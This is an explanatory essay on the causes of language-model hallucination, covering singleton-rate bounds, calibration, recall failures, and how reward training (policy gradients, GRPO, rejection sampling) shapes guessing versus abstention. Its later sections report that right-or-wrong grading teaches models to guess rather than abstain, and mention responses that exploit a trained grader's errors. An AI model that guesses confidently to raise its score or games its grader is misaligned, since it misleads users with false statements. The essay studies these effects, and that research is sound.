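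Alan Turing came up with the idea of using facts seen once to estimate how many remain unseen. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and eight species appear in the log only once. If she shuffles the log, the chance that the last entry is a species found nowhere else in it is 8 in 100. Her next sighting will follow 100 others, where that last entry follows 99, so the chance that it will be a new species is also about 8%. In the same way, the singleton rate estimates how often the next question will be one whose answer never appears in the training text.

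This bound therefore applies to errors about facts missing from the text. It holds even if the model remembers every singleton perfectly.

To get from missing facts to errors, Kalai and colleagues use the fact that a model's output cannot depend on answers it has never seen. One can therefore imagine that somebody picks those answers only after training has finished. On these questions, no way of sorting true answers from false ones can do better than chance on average, so m is at least about half of the missing share. Theorem 1 doubles m, which gives the whole of it. The result is Theorem 3, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

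err ≥ sr − 2/F − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

F is now the smallest number of false answers to any question. The third term allows for chance differences between the singleton rate and the share of facts that are really missing. For a singleton rate of 0.2 and 364 wrong dates per person, the bound depends heavily on the number of examples:

| Training examples (N) | 2/F | Allowance for chance | Bound before subtracting δ |
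|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.903 | −0.71 |
| 1 million | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.19 |

With a billion examples, the share of the model's responses that are false is at least 19% minus the calibration term. With 10,000 examples, this lower bound is negative, so it gives no information.

Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated program that memorises every answer in the training text. On other questions, it abstains as often as the text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With a billion training examples, its error rate is at most about 20%, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum error rate in this setting.

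The singleton rate of 0.2 is only an illustration. The rate is close to zero for the capitals of countries, which appear often and which models rarely get wrong. It could be high for dates in obituaries or remarks in the minutes of town meetings. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, the share of items that occur only once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Developers can also raise the rate by removing duplicate documents, since some repeated facts then appear only once.

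### Experiments on repetition and calibration

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the previous one alone, and trained them on lists giving a film's actors, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. A share below the singleton rate is consistent with the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

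They then trained versions of two older language models, T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with seven details each. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and lower rates again led to fewer false statements.

To vary calibration without changing the singleton rate, Miao and Kearns repeated some of the training examples. In one test, at a singleton rate of 27.65%, they trained the smallest T5 model normally for two thirds of the run and then showed it 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose, and the rate of false statements fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions about the biographies stayed roughly the same, although it would have kept improving slowly under normal training.

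In GPT-2, by contrast, repeating examples at the end of training increased false statements, while repeating examples at the start reduced false statements by 8–10%. Repeating them at both points made little or no difference in any of the models. GPT-2 has the same basic design as most current chatbots, so its result is probably the better guide to how repetition could affect them.

Miao and Kearns measured the 40% reduction on biographies that the model wrote freely, not on answers to questions, so the reduction may simply reflect the model writing more often about the few people whose biographies it had seen many more times. Miao and Kearns give a similar explanation, that repetition moves probability from uncertain statements to ones the model has learned well. This makes the model's free writing more accurate but adds no information about other people.

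### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

The singleton rate cannot explain every invented fact. Most references should appear in the training text several times, because authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and indexes and other papers cite them. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a simple database built from the same text would reproduce the titles reliably.

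*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022) measures how much a model's recall depends on repetition. For a question such as where Dante was born, it counts the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten such documents and more than 55% of questions with 10,000.

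People who could read the relevant passages did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also removed the relevant documents for some questions from the training data and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had previously had many relevant documents, so the documents probably caused much of the difference in accuracy between common and rare facts. They extended the trend to larger models and estimated that good accuracy on rare facts might require a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times as many as BLOOM had.

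More recent evidence suggests that storage is no longer the main obstacle, at least for facts in Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. They gave each model the passage leading up to a fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right in more than half of its gradable attempts. They then asked about the same fact without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of them when they answered without a reasoning trace.

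| Gemini-3-Pro, without a reasoning trace | Most-read fifth of pages | Least-read fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Rarity therefore affected recall much more than storage. But many websites copy Wikipedia, and developers are likely to favour it as training text, so even the facts on its least-read pages are probably not singletons. A fact that appears only once, for example in the minutes of a local council, may well not be stored at all.

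The order in which training text states a fact also affects whether a model can recall it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

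Berglund and colleagues did not know what text GPT-4 was trained on, so they also trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. They worded each fact in 30 ways but always kept the name and description in the same order. After training on descriptions followed by names, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions but the right description for almost none of the names. When they trained it on names followed by descriptions and then prompted it with a description, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name.

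The training loss helps explain why a model can fail to reverse a statement it learned in training. A sentence of the form "A is B" trains the model to give B a high probability after A. It does not directly train the model to give A a high probability after B, which is a separate prediction. The model can still reverse a statement that appears in its prompt, so it has the necessary logic.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that the problem remains even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order. Models did far better on reversed questions when they were also trained on a reversed copy of the text that kept names and similar phrases intact.

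Calderon and colleagues found a smaller gap. Without a reasoning trace, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the model could choose from a list of answers, which suggests that it had stored the connection but could not always produce the name. With a reasoning trace, the gap shrank from nine points to two.

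### Patterns that a model represents badly

A model can also fail on questions that follow a regular rule. Before neural networks, many language models were trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. In the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind", the word after "out of" depends on the first word of the sentence, but a trigram model predicts it from "out of" alone. If both sentences are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half of the time.

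Kalai and colleagues generalise this in Theorem 4, for questions with exactly one right answer among at least C choices:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt

Here opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can reach. The trigram model has two choices and an opt of 1/2, so its error rate is at least 1/2. More training text would not lower this limit, however accurate the text was.

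Letter counting may be a modern example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, although the right answer is 1. A model may receive this word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a reasoning trace, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

But tokens may not be the main reason models make mistakes about the letters in words. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on a large set of such questions. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77.3% of the time, and the best, GPT-4o, did so 89.5% of the time. The number of tokens in a word barely correlated with accuracy (−0.05). The length of the word (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31) correlated more strongly. Tokens had a clearer effect on questions about where a letter first appears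 in a word. Accuracy on these fell as the token containing the letter got longer.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studies letter counting in small open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. When the models had to give the count as their next token, they were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing between 1, 2 and 3. Yet a simple classifier could read information about the letters from the models' early and middle layers. Parts of the last layers lowered the probability of the right answer. At least in these models, the information was present but the model failed to use it.

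### The assumptions behind the bound

Three assumptions support the singleton bound: that the facts are random, that the text contains no errors, and that the model is calibrated.

Real facts are seldom completely random. A person's name is some evidence of where they were born, and a model may work out someone's city from their employer, as in Abreu and colleagues' experiments. Where such clues exist, a model can be right about facts it has never seen, and the bound does not apply. Birthdays fit the assumption of randomness well, but it is unclear how many of the facts people ask chatbots about also fit it.

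Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text to show that errors remain even under ideal conditions. They expect false training text to add further errors, but their theorems do not cover that case.

Calibration is the assumption most open to dispute, because the bound is uninformative if δ is large. Next-token training tends to keep δ small. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after next-token training, but less so after further training with rewards. All chatbots have had such further training, so the bound does not directly limit their error rates.

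Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that bad calibration alone is not enough for a model to avoid hallucination. They use "innovation" to mean the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training text. Like Kalai and Vempala, they assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that very few of them are. If at most K of U unseen statements are true, each one is true with a probability of at most K/U. On average, at least 1 − K/U of the model's innovation therefore goes to false statements, however the model spreads its probability among the unseen statements.

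A model that always answers "March 7" for an unknown birthday is badly calibrated and still nearly always wrong. Lowering the temperature does not help, because nothing in the training text makes one unseen date more likely than another. More text does not solve the problem either while the model still produces unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala's weaker version of the bound had left open the possibility that it would, but Das and Srivastava ruled that out.

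This result has the same limitation as the earlier ones, because a "fact" here means any statement that the source of the training text could have produced, whether or not it is true. It also relies on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which leaves out anything a model could correctly deduce.

### Why hallucination is not inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable in language models, contrary to a common conclusion. Anyone could build a program that answers questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of ordinary text.

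This is consistent with Theorem 1. In the missing birthday example, suppose that "I don't know" is also a valid response, but the text always gives the date. A model that always abstains makes no errors. It puts all its probability on a response that the text never uses, so δ = 1 and the bound falls below zero. For facts like these, the theorem only rules out a model that is both well calibrated and free of errors.

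A model does not need to be large to abstain. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can decline every question in the language, whereas a model with a little knowledge of it has to estimate its confidence in each answer.

Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough to prevent these errors, because Theorem 3 holds however many the text contains. A calibrated model learns how often writers abstain on a topic, but writers abstain when they themselves lack a fact. The author of an obituary knows when the person was born, so a model that has never read the obituary would have to abstain where the author would give a date.

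Next-token training penalises a model for answering "I don't know" when the training text gives a date. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss on the true date is ln 365, or 5.90. If it moves 90% of that probability to "I don't know" and leaves the rest evenly spread, its loss rises to ln 3,650, or 8.20. Later training can reward abstention, but only if the grader scores "I don't know" higher than a wrong date.

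## How a reward changes the probability of each token

Training with rewards makes a response more probable if it scores above the model's current average on that question, and less probable if it scores below. This applies to both outcome and process supervision. Whether a response is true can affect the calculation only through the reward, because everything else comes from the model's own probabilities. If a grader gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong date, the reward doesn't favour one over the other.

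### From a reward to a gradient

Suppose a model, asked for someone's birthday, gives the right date with probability 0.3, a wrong date with probability 0.5 and "I don't know" with probability 0.2. This example treats all wrong dates as a single response to keep the arithmetic short.

A model computes a number for each option, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

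pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of response i and pᵢ is its probability. Raising one logit makes that response more probable and all the others less so. Real models assign logits to tokens rather than whole responses, but the calculation is the same.

If response i earns a reward of rᵢ, the model's expected reward is J = Σ pᵢrᵢ. Training increases J by moving each logit in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which J changes with that logit. A change in zᵢ changes pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and every other pⱼ at the rate −pᵢpⱼ. Multiplying these rates by the rewards and adding them up gives

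∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ × (rᵢ − J)

The term in brackets is the advantage, the amount by which the response's reward exceeds the model's average reward. The gradient is therefore the response's probability times its advantage. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves the same result for any softmax choice between actions.

The table compares two ways of grading the birthday question. Both give 1 for the right date and 0 for "I don't know", but they differ on wrong dates. The average reward is 0.3 if a wrong date earns 0, and −0.2 if it earns −1.

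| Response | Probability | Gradient if a wrong date earns 0 | Gradient if a wrong date earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.7 = +0.21 | 0.3 × 1.2 = +0.36 |
| Wrong date | 0.5 | 0.5 × −0.3 = −0.15 | 0.5 × −0.8 = −0.40 |
| "I don't know" | 0.2 | 0.2 × −0.3 = −0.06 | 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.04 |

Training makes the model abstain less if wrong dates carry no penalty, and more if they do. "I don't know" earns 0 either way, but the penalty lowers the average reward from above 0 to below it.

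The average reward also changes during training. Once the right date becomes more common than the wrong ones, the average rises above zero and abstention starts to decline again. If the model has almost no information about a birthday, wrong dates still outnumber right ones and abstention keeps rising.

A model cannot compute the expected reward exactly, because that would require grading every possible response. Training therefore samples responses and adjusts the logits after each one. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, gives the size of each adjustment. If the sampled response has probability p and advantage A, its own logit moves by (1 − p) × A, and the logit of any other response with probability q moves by −q × A. A setting called the learning rate scales all of these changes. In the birthday example, with no penalty for wrong dates, they are:

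| Sampled response | How often | Right date | Wrong date | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | 30% | +0.49 | −0.35 | −0.14 |
| Wrong date | 50% | +0.09 | −0.15 | +0.06 |
| "I don't know" | 20% | +0.09 | +0.15 | −0.24 |
| Weighted average | | +0.21 | −0.15 | −0.06 |

The weighted averages match the gradients above. When the model samples "I don't know", the update raises the logit of a wrong date by 0.15, because lowering the probability of one response shifts probability to all the others, including false ones.

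A response that the model almost never gives has a gradient close to zero. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, the gradient for the correct date is about 0.003, compared with 0.21 in the example.

The calculation also depends on treating the wrong dates as one response. If the model instead spreads the 0.5 probability evenly over 364 wrong dates, and wrong dates earn 0, the gradient for each is only −0.0004, while for "I don't know" it is still −0.06. The probability of abstaining then falls relative to that of each wrong date, although both earn the same reward. If wrong dates earn −1, the probability of abstaining rises relative to theirs, whether they are treated as one response or as 364. In a real model the responses also share parameters, so a change to one date affects others, and a habit of guessing or abstaining can spread to other questions.

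### The optimum with a penalty for change

If training only maximises reward, nothing keeps the model close to where it started. This is a problem when the grader is itself a trained model, because the responses that score highest may be the ones that exploit its errors. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Training then maximises

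E[r] − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

where p is the model in training, p₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The best possible distribution has a simple form:

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The new probability of each response y is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward, then divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call the result the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

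Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the formula by rewriting the objective as

E[r] − β × KL(p ‖ p₀) = β ln Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

Training cannot change Z, which depends only on the starting model, the rewards and β. The right-hand side is therefore largest when the last divergence is zero, that is, when p equals p*. Training with a reward and a penalty thus moves the model towards p*, a reweighted version of the starting model, whereas next-token training moves a model towards its training text.

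In the birthday example, with β = 1 and no penalty for wrong dates, the right date's probability is multiplied by e, or about 2.72, and the other two by 1:

| Response | Before | Times exp(r/β) | After dividing by Z = 1.515 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | 0.30 | 0.815 | 0.54 |
| Wrong date | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.33 |
| "I don't know" | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.13 |

The model is right more often, but it still gives 2.5 wrong dates for every abstention. Earlier training set that ratio, and a reward that scores both responses the same does not change it. If wrong dates earn −1, the optimal probabilities are 0.68 for the right date, 0.15 for a wrong date and 0.17 for "I don't know", so the model abstains slightly more often than it errs. Whether the wrong dates count as one response or as 364 affects the first steps of training but not these results.

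A smaller β allows larger changes. Dymetman shows that the β needed for a given success rate depends on the starting model. To be right 90% of the time, a model that starts at 10% needs a β of 0.23, and one that starts at 50% needs 0.45. The model in the birthday example would need about 0.33. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which gives only rewarded responses and keeps their relative probabilities from the starting model.

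Real training can end up far from this optimum. Dymetman trained a tiny model on sequences of three tokens, with a reward whenever the first and last tokens matched. The filtered model would have produced all nine sequences that met this condition. But the trained model predicted each token from only the previous one, so it could not in general match the third token to the first. At β = 0.1, it put 97% of its probability on one sequence that repeated the same token three times. Language models are far more flexible, but they too may be unable to match the filtered model exactly. Training could then eliminate a careful wording even if it received the same reward as an overconfident one.

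Some developers leave out the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model for science and mathematics questions that was trained without one because the two graphics processors used for training did not have enough memory for a second copy of the model. Without a penalty, every mix of fully rewarded responses earns the same reward, so the mix that training produces depends on the starting point, the samples and how long training lasts.

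### Credit for tokens and steps

The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. This turns a reward for a response into a change in each token. Since the gradient of a probability P is P times the gradient of ln P, the gradient of the expected reward is

∇J = E[(r − b) × Σₜ ∇ ln P(xₜ | prompt, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)]

The average is over the model's own responses, and xₜ is the token at position t. The baseline b is usually an estimate of the model's average reward on the prompt. Subtracting it doesn't change the average gradient, because probabilities add up to 1, but it makes gradient estimates from a limited number of samples less noisy.

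*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses one general formula for this method and for training on example text. Both raise or lower ln P for each token according to a weight. The weight is 1 for every token of example text. In training with rewards, the model writes the text itself, and the weight is the advantage, which can be negative.

If the reward depends only on the final answer, r − b is the same at every position. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) states as a theorem that every token of a response then receives the same credit, whether it belongs to a decisive step or is filler. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of about 23,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition. With a reward based only on the final answer,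 all the tokens in a response of that length would receive the same credit.

When tokens receive equal credit, the logits of less probable tokens change more. Under Li's formula, an advantage of 0.7 raises the logit of a token with a probability of 0.99 by only 0.007, but raises that of a token with a probability of 0.3 by 0.49. Outcome supervision therefore has the most effect where the model gave no token a high probability, for example on the first token of a date.

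Suppose a model is asked whether Australia's capital is east of Perth, and it reasons in three steps. The second step is false because it names a city other than Canberra as the capital, but the final answer is correct. Assume that the model's final answers to this question earn an average reward of 0.6, and that its steps, each marked 1 if true and 0 if false, average 0.7.

| Step | Mark | Credit from the outcome | Credit from the step's own mark |
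|---|---|---|---|
| Perth is on the west coast | 1 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| The capital is Sydney | 0 | +0.4 | −0.7 |
| Sydney is on the east coast, so the answer is yes | 1 | +0.4 | +0.3 |

Outcome supervision makes the model more likely to write that Sydney is the capital. Process supervision makes this less likely and still reinforces the two true statements.

DeepSeekMath instead credits each token with the sum of the marks for its own step and all later ones, after adjusting the marks for their average. The three steps would then receive −0.1, −0.4 and +0.3. The true statement about Perth becomes slightly less probable because a false one followed it. Over many samples, its probability also gets a boost from responses that go on to name Canberra.

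Other methods check the steps but still give the whole response one reward. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a weighted average of the marks for individual claims to the reward for the final answer. If both parts count equally, the response about Perth earns 1 + 2/3, or about 1.67, while one with three true steps earns 2. The false step lowers the reward for every token in the response, including those in the true steps.

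Outcome supervision can also discourage a false step without grading the step itself, if the step often leads to wrong answers. Suppose the question is whether Australia's capital is a seaport, and four sampled responses are identical up to the name of the city. Two say "Canberra" and correctly answer no. The other two say "Sydney", and one of them answers yes, while the other makes a second mistake and arrives at the correct answer, no. The average reward is 0.75, so each of the three responses with the correct answer has an advantage of +0.25 and the incorrect one has −0.75. "Sydney" appears in one response of each kind, so its average credit is −0.25, while "Canberra" gets +0.25.

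Sullivan and Koller (2025) proved in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that this holds generally. When several sampled responses share an opening, training on final answers has the same effect as giving that opening a step reward equal to their average outcome. Such overlaps were common when they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. But responses overlap less as they get longer. Averaging also does not help with the question about Perth, because naming Sydney leads to the right answer every time.

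Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that if the training data covers the possible steps well enough, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards. Their theorem concerns how well a model can learn to earn the reward, but a grader who sees only the answer still can't see a false step.

### Group-relative baselines

Both kinds of supervision need a baseline, which is an estimate of the model's average reward. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, often about as large as the language model itself, to predict this average. DeepSeekMath introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs less compute. For each prompt, the language model generates a group of responses (64 in DeepSeekMath's experiments), and GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

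For outcome supervision, GRPO computes the advantage of response i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose ten responses to the birthday question contain three right dates, five wrong dates and two abstentions.

| Reward for a wrong date | Mean | Standard deviation | Right date | Wrong date | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.46 | +1.53 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
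| −1 | −0.2 | 0.87 | +1.38 | −0.92 | +0.23 |

Training then applies each response's advantage to every token in that response. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. In its original form, it penalises distance from the starting model as well, and DeepSeekMath sets the weight of this penalty, β, to 0.04.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes. With rewards of 0 and 1, a single right answer in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, while each right answer has an advantage of 1 when half the group is right. Some recent work, including Aryabhata 2 and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), subtracts the mean but omits the division.

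If all responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Mishra and colleagues point out that GRPO therefore concentrates on questions the model sometimes gets right. This is a serious limitation for unknown facts, because a model that guesses evenly among 365 dates has about a 2% chance of naming the right one in eight attempts, and about 16% in 64.

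The same limitation affects abstention. If a group contains six wrong dates and two abstentions, and all of them earn 0, every advantage is zero and GRPO reinforces neither response. If wrong dates earn −1 instead, the average reward is −0.75. Before any division by the standard deviation, each abstention then has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong date −0.25. But if all eight responses are wrong dates, the advantages are zero again, whatever the penalty. GRPO can therefore reinforce abstention only if the model already abstains at least occasionally.

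### Fine-tuning on selected answers

A simpler method, called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, is to let the model generate many answers, keep those that a grader marks correct, and train on them with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. This gives correct answers a weight of 1 and incorrect answers a weight of 0. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1 is nearly the same method, except that it gives incorrect answers a negative weight.

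Out of 100 samples from the birthday example, the method would keep the 30 or so with the right date. The loss on these is lowest if the model always gives the right date, as Dymetman's filtered model does. The method discards "I don't know" answers along with the wrong dates unless the developers also keep some abstentions. If the model never gets a birthday right, the method provides no example for that question.

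*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared fine-tuning with GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open base model, using problems such as filtering a range of whole numbers and counting those that remain. In the main comparison, both methods used the same 73 prompts, which the model had solved in some but not all of eight attempts. Fine-tuning used answers that the original model had generated in advance, while GRPO generated new ones at each of 300 steps. On new problems, the model's accuracy was 67.3% before training, 66.9% after fine-tuning and 77.8% after GRPO.

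Chaudhry searched over nine settings for fine-tuning on each set of prompts but used one fixed recipe for GRPO, which gave fine-tuning an advantage. GRPO generated more answers than fine-tuning in the main comparison, but it also led by 8 to 9 points on two other sets of prompts where both methods generated the same number.

Part of the difference arose because the answers came from an earlier version of the model and became less relevant to its mistakes as it changed. When Chaudhry fine-tuned in three rounds and generated new answers between them, accuracy rose to 70.1%, which closed about 30% of the gap. The rest may come from GRPO's use of incorrect answers or from its generating new samples a hundred times as often, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

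Easy problems may also have held fine-tuning back, because a model answers them correctly more often and they therefore supply more of the training data. The problem set had about equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems, but only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept for fine-tuning were for hard ones. GRPO made most of its gains on hard problems.

Earlier work disagrees about how useful incorrect answers are. In DeepSeekMath's experiments, GRPO did better than fine-tuning on correct answers, even when both sampled from the current model. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes GRPO's main benefit to ignoring prompts on which all answers are right or all are wrong. Chaudhry's results do not support that explanation for fine-tuning, which did no better when it used only prompts with both right and wrong answers. However, Chaudhry tested one model on one kind of artificial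 problem, so the question remains open for other tasks, including factual questions.

### Choosing among samples without training

A reward model can also improve answers without changing the language model. In best-of-N selection, the language model generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If the model in the birthday example generates ten responses, the chance that at least one gives the right date is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A reward model that always picked a correct response when there was one would therefore give the user the right date 97% of the time. But the language model's probabilities would still be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so without selection it would be right only 30% of the time.

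Chaudhry's untrained model similarly solved 98 of 100 test problems at least once when given 64 attempts at each. It could therefore have scored 98% if a selector had picked a correct answer whenever there was one, but the selector would have needed a way to identify correct answers.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of selection with reward models in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A version of GPT-4 generated up to 1,860 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a process reward model chose one. The chosen solution had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems, a result of the generator and the reward model together. The researchers deliberately did not train the generator with rewards, so it did not become more likely to write a correct solution by itself.

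The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score the whole solution. If it assigned probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.95 to the three steps about Perth, the response would score 0.09. A response that named Canberra and scored 0.95 on all three steps would get 0.86, so the selector would choose it. This selection would leave the language model just as likely to write "Sydney" next time.

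Best-of-N selection requires extra computation for every question, while training requires a lot of computation up front and then affects every later response. Selection can't damage the model's other abilities because it leaves the parameters unchanged. Developers can also combine the two by training the model on the selected responses, which is a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

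## Rewarding only the final answer

Outcome supervision usually marks each final answer right or wrong and gives "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer. Guessing can therefore raise a model's reward but never lower it, so a model earns the most by answering every question. In experiments with small open models, this kind of training reduced abstention almost to zero. Rewarding abstentions more than wrong answers makes models abstain again, but they usually give fewer right answers as well.

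### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong marking. Their Observation 1 assumes that the grader gives every response a 0 or a 1, accepts at least one response, and gives all abstentions 0. It is uncertain which responses the grader accepts, but the model can assign each one a probability of being right. Since at least one response is right, these probabilities add up to at least 1, so at least one is above zero. Giving that response therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores zero.

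Suppose a test asks for the birthdays of 3,650 people whose dates appear nowhere in the training text. A model that answers "March 7" every time gets about ten right by chance, while a model that always abstains gets none. The guessing model ranks higher, although it makes about 3,640 false statements and the other makes none.

Web search does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search fails to find the answer, a guess is still worth more than an abstention. On questions that have no right answer, a guess and an abstention both score zero, so the marking gives the model no reason to prefer one over the other.

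### Training rewards and benchmark scores

People often confuse two ways this argument can explain guessing. Rewards during training may teach a model to guess. Benchmarks may also favour guessing, because developers use them to compare versions of a model and tend to keep the versions that score well. A benchmark score does not change a model's parameters by itself, and Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

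"Why Language Models Hallucinate" surveys ten benchmarks that popular leaderboards used in 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade chats on a ten-point scale. A response that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair response with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a partly false answer may score higher than an honest abstention.

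The survey shows what the tests reward, but not how developers choose their models. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues measured accuracy of 20.6% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 16.0% for its later GPT-5-mini. Someone who looked only at accuracy would prefer o4-mini, even though it answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, so lower accuracy does not always stop a developer from releasing a more cautious model.

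The claim about training is easier to test, because researchers can train a model and count its abstentions before and after.

### Fewer refusals after training

An early sign of the problem came from OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025 with a system card, a report on their safety tests (OpenAI, 2025). One of these tests was PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The table gives OpenAI's figures for right and wrong answers. If both are shares of all questions, the last column is the share of responses that were neither.

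| PersonQA | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (older) | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims than o1, and therefore more true and more false ones. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less, but wrote that the difference between o1 and o3 needed more research. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because OpenAI trained all three models with rewards and the models also differ in other ways.

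*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) compared four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, before and after training that rewarded correct final answers to about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

The researchers then tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as word problems with a missing number. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. Refusals fell for all four models on all three sets, one of which contained factual questions such as where all aliens are located.

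The training problems all had answers, so declining to answer was never right. In a second version of the training, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable variants and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. On the remaining problems, wrong answers and refusals both still earned 0.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training | Answerable problems only | 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
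| Refusals on unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Refusals on unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy on a 2023 mathematics competition | 57% | 50% |

The right share of unanswerable problems depended on the model. The smallest model barely learned to refuse at 10% and needed 30%. At 50%, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from 36% to 25%.

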